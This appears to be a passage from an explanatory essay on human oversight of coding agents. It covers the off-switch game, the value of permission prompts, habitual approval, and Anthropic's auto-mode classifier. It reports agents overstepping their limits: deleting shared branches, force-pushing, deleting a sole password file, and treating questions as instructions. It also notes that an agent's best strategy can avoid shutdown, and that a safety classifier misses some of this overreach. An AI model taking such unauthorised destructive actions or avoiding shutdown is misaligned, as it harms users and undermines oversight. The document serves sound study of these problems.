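E is the average under the robot's belief about U, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The first term then includes all the possible good outcomes and none of the bad ones, so Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Δ is again the value of information, which here comes from the person's decision whether to veto the action.

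The result holds only if the robot is uncertain of U and the person is competent. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing from a veto, so deferring is its best choice only if the person never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A designer also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what the person wants can't choose a useful action to propose.

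They also analysed a person who makes mistakes and allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U / β))

where a larger β means a less reliable person. Such a person errs mostly when little is at stake. However large β is, the probability of allowing a harmful action stays below one half. Anthropic's testers allowed 86% of the dangerous commands, so no value of β describes them. Someone approving out of habit isn't weighing up the action badly. They aren't weighing it up at all, and their answer hardly depends on U.

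The person in the game also knows what the action is worth, but a programmer looking at an opaque command may not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that when the person has limited information, an agent's best strategy sometimes avoids shutdown, even though the person is perfectly rational. This supports giving people better information as much as it supports giving agents more freedom. A programmer who saw which files a command would delete would be closer to the person in the original game.

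### What a prompt is worth

The original game has no query cost either. To see how much this matters, suppose a proposed action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.93 and −50 with probability 0.07, and a refused action is worth 0. An agent that acts without asking earns 0.93 × 10 − 0.07 × 50 = 5.8 on average.

| How the user answers prompts | Average value before the query cost |
|---|---|
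| No prompt, the agent just acts | 5.8 |
| Refuses every bad action | 9.3 |
| Refuses half of the bad actions | 7.55 |
| Refuses 13.6% of them, like the testers | 6.28 |
| Approves everything | 5.8 |

In each case the user approves all the good actions. A prompt is worth 3.5 times the share of bad actions the user catches, minus the query cost. An attentive user therefore adds 3.5 before that cost, while for a user who approves everything, each prompt only subtracts the cost. If the query cost is 1, prompts are worthwhile only when the user catches at least 29% of the bad actions, and the testers would have caught far fewer.

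The share of harmful actions a user catches also depends on how many prompts they see. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, seven of them harmful, and asks about every one. If the user catches 17% of the harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they will stop about 0.8 of the seven. If the agent could pick out 20 doubtful actions that included six of the harmful ones, and asked only about those, a user who caught 17% would stop about one, slightly more than before, with a fifth as many prompts.

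Habitual approval also makes the user's answers a poor source of reward. In the example, 7% of all proposed actions are bad, and of those that a user like the testers approves, 6.1% are still bad. A designer who counted each approval as a success would learn almost nothing about which actions the user wanted.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Skipping the prompts is understandable, but users may underestimate their value. Every prompt interrupts users immediately, while the harm it might prevent is rare, and some users will never have seen it.

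### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people supervised Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt. But interrupting works best for mistakes that develop slowly. A programmer may notice within minutes that the agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program,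 but a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone reacts.

Claude also stopped of its own accord. The study sorted 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause, and the most common were these:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
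| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In 59% of its stops, Claude was offering a choice between approaches, clarifying a vague request or seeking approval, all of which concern what the user wants. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This suggests that its questions are somewhat related to its uncertainty. The study couldn't determine whether Claude stopped at the right moments or its questions were necessary.

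Claude itself did the sorting, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check it. If Claude tends to misread why users interrupt, the table will contain the same error. Some of the rise in automatic approval with experience may just come from people finding the setting, since the default required approval. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, and they may take on harder tasks that need more correction. All the data come from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026.

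The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons for stepping in. They did so because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had changed more than they requested (51%), or was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). In the same survey, 65% said an agent should pause for changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should pause when instructions are ambiguous.

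### What "clean up old branches" allows

Anthropic released a preview of auto mode in March 2026, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, judges actions in the user's place. The classifier decides whether an action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

Authorisation is harder to judge because it depends on the user's goal, and the classifier has little evidence of that goal beyond the user's words. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program, some kept on a programmer's own computer and others shared through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

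The request fits both goals, so the agent can't tell from it which one the user had. Suppose that deleting the shared branches is worth +10 if the user meant them and −50 if not, and let p be the probability that the user meant them. Deleting them is better than leaving them alone only if p is above 83%. If the agent can also ask and get a reliable answer, and asking lowers the payoff by 1, it should delete without asking only if p is above 98%, which is more confidence than four words about old branches can justify.

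Auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. It treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so it does not take a question like "can we fix this?" as an instruction to fix anything.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, because every case came from a session where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

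In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes waiting for review). The agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, and the classifier treated the user's request as permission. In other cases it treated approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one. Another person reading the same conversation could make either mistake, but a user who was paying attention wouldn't.

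With these rates, the earlier example gives an average of about 8.7. That is higher than the average with a user who catches half the bad actions, and higher than with a perfectly attentive user if each prompt subtracts more than about 0.6. The comparison is rough, because the 7% of bad actions is invented and the classifier may do worse on other kinds of work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode missed 81% of overreaching actions when they made the scope or risk of the requests deliberately unclear. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to the different workload, and don't dispute that figure.

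Users can reduce the problem by saying more. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks with permission checks turned off and recorded whether they did anything outside the task. In one task, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted the password file.

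They then compared two versions of each request, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code overreached in 0% of the scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. (The similarity to auto mode's miss rate is a coincidence, since that figure measures how often a classifier let an agent overreach.) The statement works because it gives the agent part of the hidden goal, but someone has to write it. The person tidying the folder would have had to remember the password file to mention it.

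Agents also differ in how much they read into the same words. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had another model continue it in the user's role. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow, and never asked for a change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 treated these questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. Across all the scenarios, serious overreaching was uncommon, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest possible score for it.

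### The classifier and the human reviewer compared

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans on 14 August 2026, after testing its classifier on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 human testers. The classifier blocked 89% of them, compared with the testers' 13.6%, and did equally well early and late in a session. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed.

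The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the test covers only half of the classifier's job. The planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user's goal was. The classifier was already good at recognising danger in March, and most of the misses Anthropic looked at then came from misjudging consent. The test therefore provides little evidence about cases like the old branches, where the same command is right for one user and disastrous for another. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases that no classifier can match, because the user knows which branches they meant.

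Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These cases are more relevant to consent, but users had chosen their own mode. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if the approval prompts prevented some. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session.

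Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these comparisons of its own product. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially of the company's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

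By December 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. For sensitive work and unfamiliar code, the guide recommends switching to manual mode, which asks before most edits, commands and network access. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
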